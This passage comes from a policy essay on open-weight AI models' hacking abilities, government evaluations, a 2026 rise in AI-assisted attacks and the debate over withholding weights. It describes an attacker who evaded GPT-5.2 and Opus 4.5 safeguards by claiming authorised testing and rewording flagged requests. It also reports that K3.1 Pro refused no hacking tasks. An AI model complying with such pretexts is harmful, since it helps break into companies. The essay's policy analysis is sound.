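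Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, and the same is probably true of K3.1 Pro. If so, removing attack material from its training data would take away some specialised knowledge but leave the ability to read a program and find its flaws. Users could also train the model on the missing material. This would probably be easier than with Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left out certain viruses, because hacking guides are widely available online.

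Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not check any of Moonshot's figures until the weights came out. They can now test the published model, but not the version that scored 90.5%, unless Moonshot shares it.

AISI's December results suggest that the reduction was too small to matter much. K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers did not need to jailbreak or alter it. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

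In July, British and American government testers had still found K3 far behind top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers its ability to turn known flaws into exploits. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). This may be the same test that Moonshot used, since K3's score is so close to Moonshot's 33%. If it is, K3.1 Pro passed July's American average three months later, even after Moonshot had weakened the model.

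Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring a dangerous ability, reducing it and publishing both scores. Z.ai instead relied on a very short staged release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company spent the two weeks before GLM-5.3's release evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

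Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Nippon.com reports that AI may have played a part in many of the breaches.

It is unclear how much of this open weights caused. The British agency names them as one of two routes, but nobody appears to have published how many attacks used each. K3.1 Pro can't explain the rise in September and October, because its weights came out on 4 November. GLM-5.3's release fits the timing better, and since June hackers on Russian-language forums had been discussing how easily they could jailbreak its predecessor. But matching dates are weak evidence, and a single flaw in a popular product could also produce hundreds of breach reports in Japan, with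 or without AI.

Attacks with open models are hard to trace because no developer holds records of them. Closed models may therefore be overrepresented among well-documented attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes one such attack, in which a young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Investigators knew what he had done because they obtained a copy of his working files, which included his résumé.

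The attacker had little skill and often gave only vague instructions. He told the models that he was doing authorised testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When this happened, he reworded the request less aggressively and carried on. Defenders had no head start against him, because he had the same models as everyone else. Uren adds that the attacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody could flag anything.

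The flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, have even less to do with open weights. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation.

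Closed models thus helped defenders find the flaws first, but a leak shortened the defenders' head start. Open models could have made the following days more dangerous, since GLM-5.3 had already built attacks from published Firefox fixes. No public evidence ties an open model to the PHP attacks.

### Preparing for open models or holding them back

If powerful models will soon be free to download, governments might do better to prepare for them than to try to stop their release. Uren calls efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and should make their own and companies' systems more secure.

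The policy researcher Helen Toner made a more moderate version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Reaching a new level of ability is very expensive for the first developer, but the cost falls quickly for those who follow. Toner calls the period before others catch up an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to build defences. AISI similarly describes the lag as time to prepare. On this view, restricted access can be useful as long as nobody treats it as a permanent solution.

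In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but it's also a reason to worry about resilience, because a large company may take months to change how it installs patches, while the man in Addis Ababa didn't need an organisation's approval to act.

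In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that openness had served software well, but argued that for some future models its dangers would outweigh its benefits. They recommended that developers of those models keep the weights private, at least at first, and look for other ways to provide the benefits, such as giving researchers controlled access. The strongest point in their favour, which Collingridge would have made too, is that a developer can always publish weights later but can't take them back afterwards.

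Withholding weights works only if nearly every capable developer does it, and in 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. A US ban on open weights in November would have stopped Ergo, but attackers could still have downloaded the stronger K3.1 Pro. American hospitals and universities that need a model on their own machines would have become more dependent on Chinese developers. An international agreement could avoid this. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's changes suggest that Chinese developers also worry about misuse, but both companies continued to publish weights.

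In cybersecurity, restricting a model for five months is worthwhile if defenders spend the time repairing and updating software. Uren gives this too little weight, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws with an early version of Mythos Preview. Five months would help much less in biology, where defences take longer to develop. In SaferAI's test, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in biology too. Nobody can start on a vaccine for a new virus until the virus exists, so open models would catch up before a vaccine was ready, however early vetted scientists got access. Defenders would instead have to prepare measures that work against many threats, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Until those are in place, the case for withholding a model that could help start a pandemic is much stronger than the case for withholding one that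 finds software flaws.
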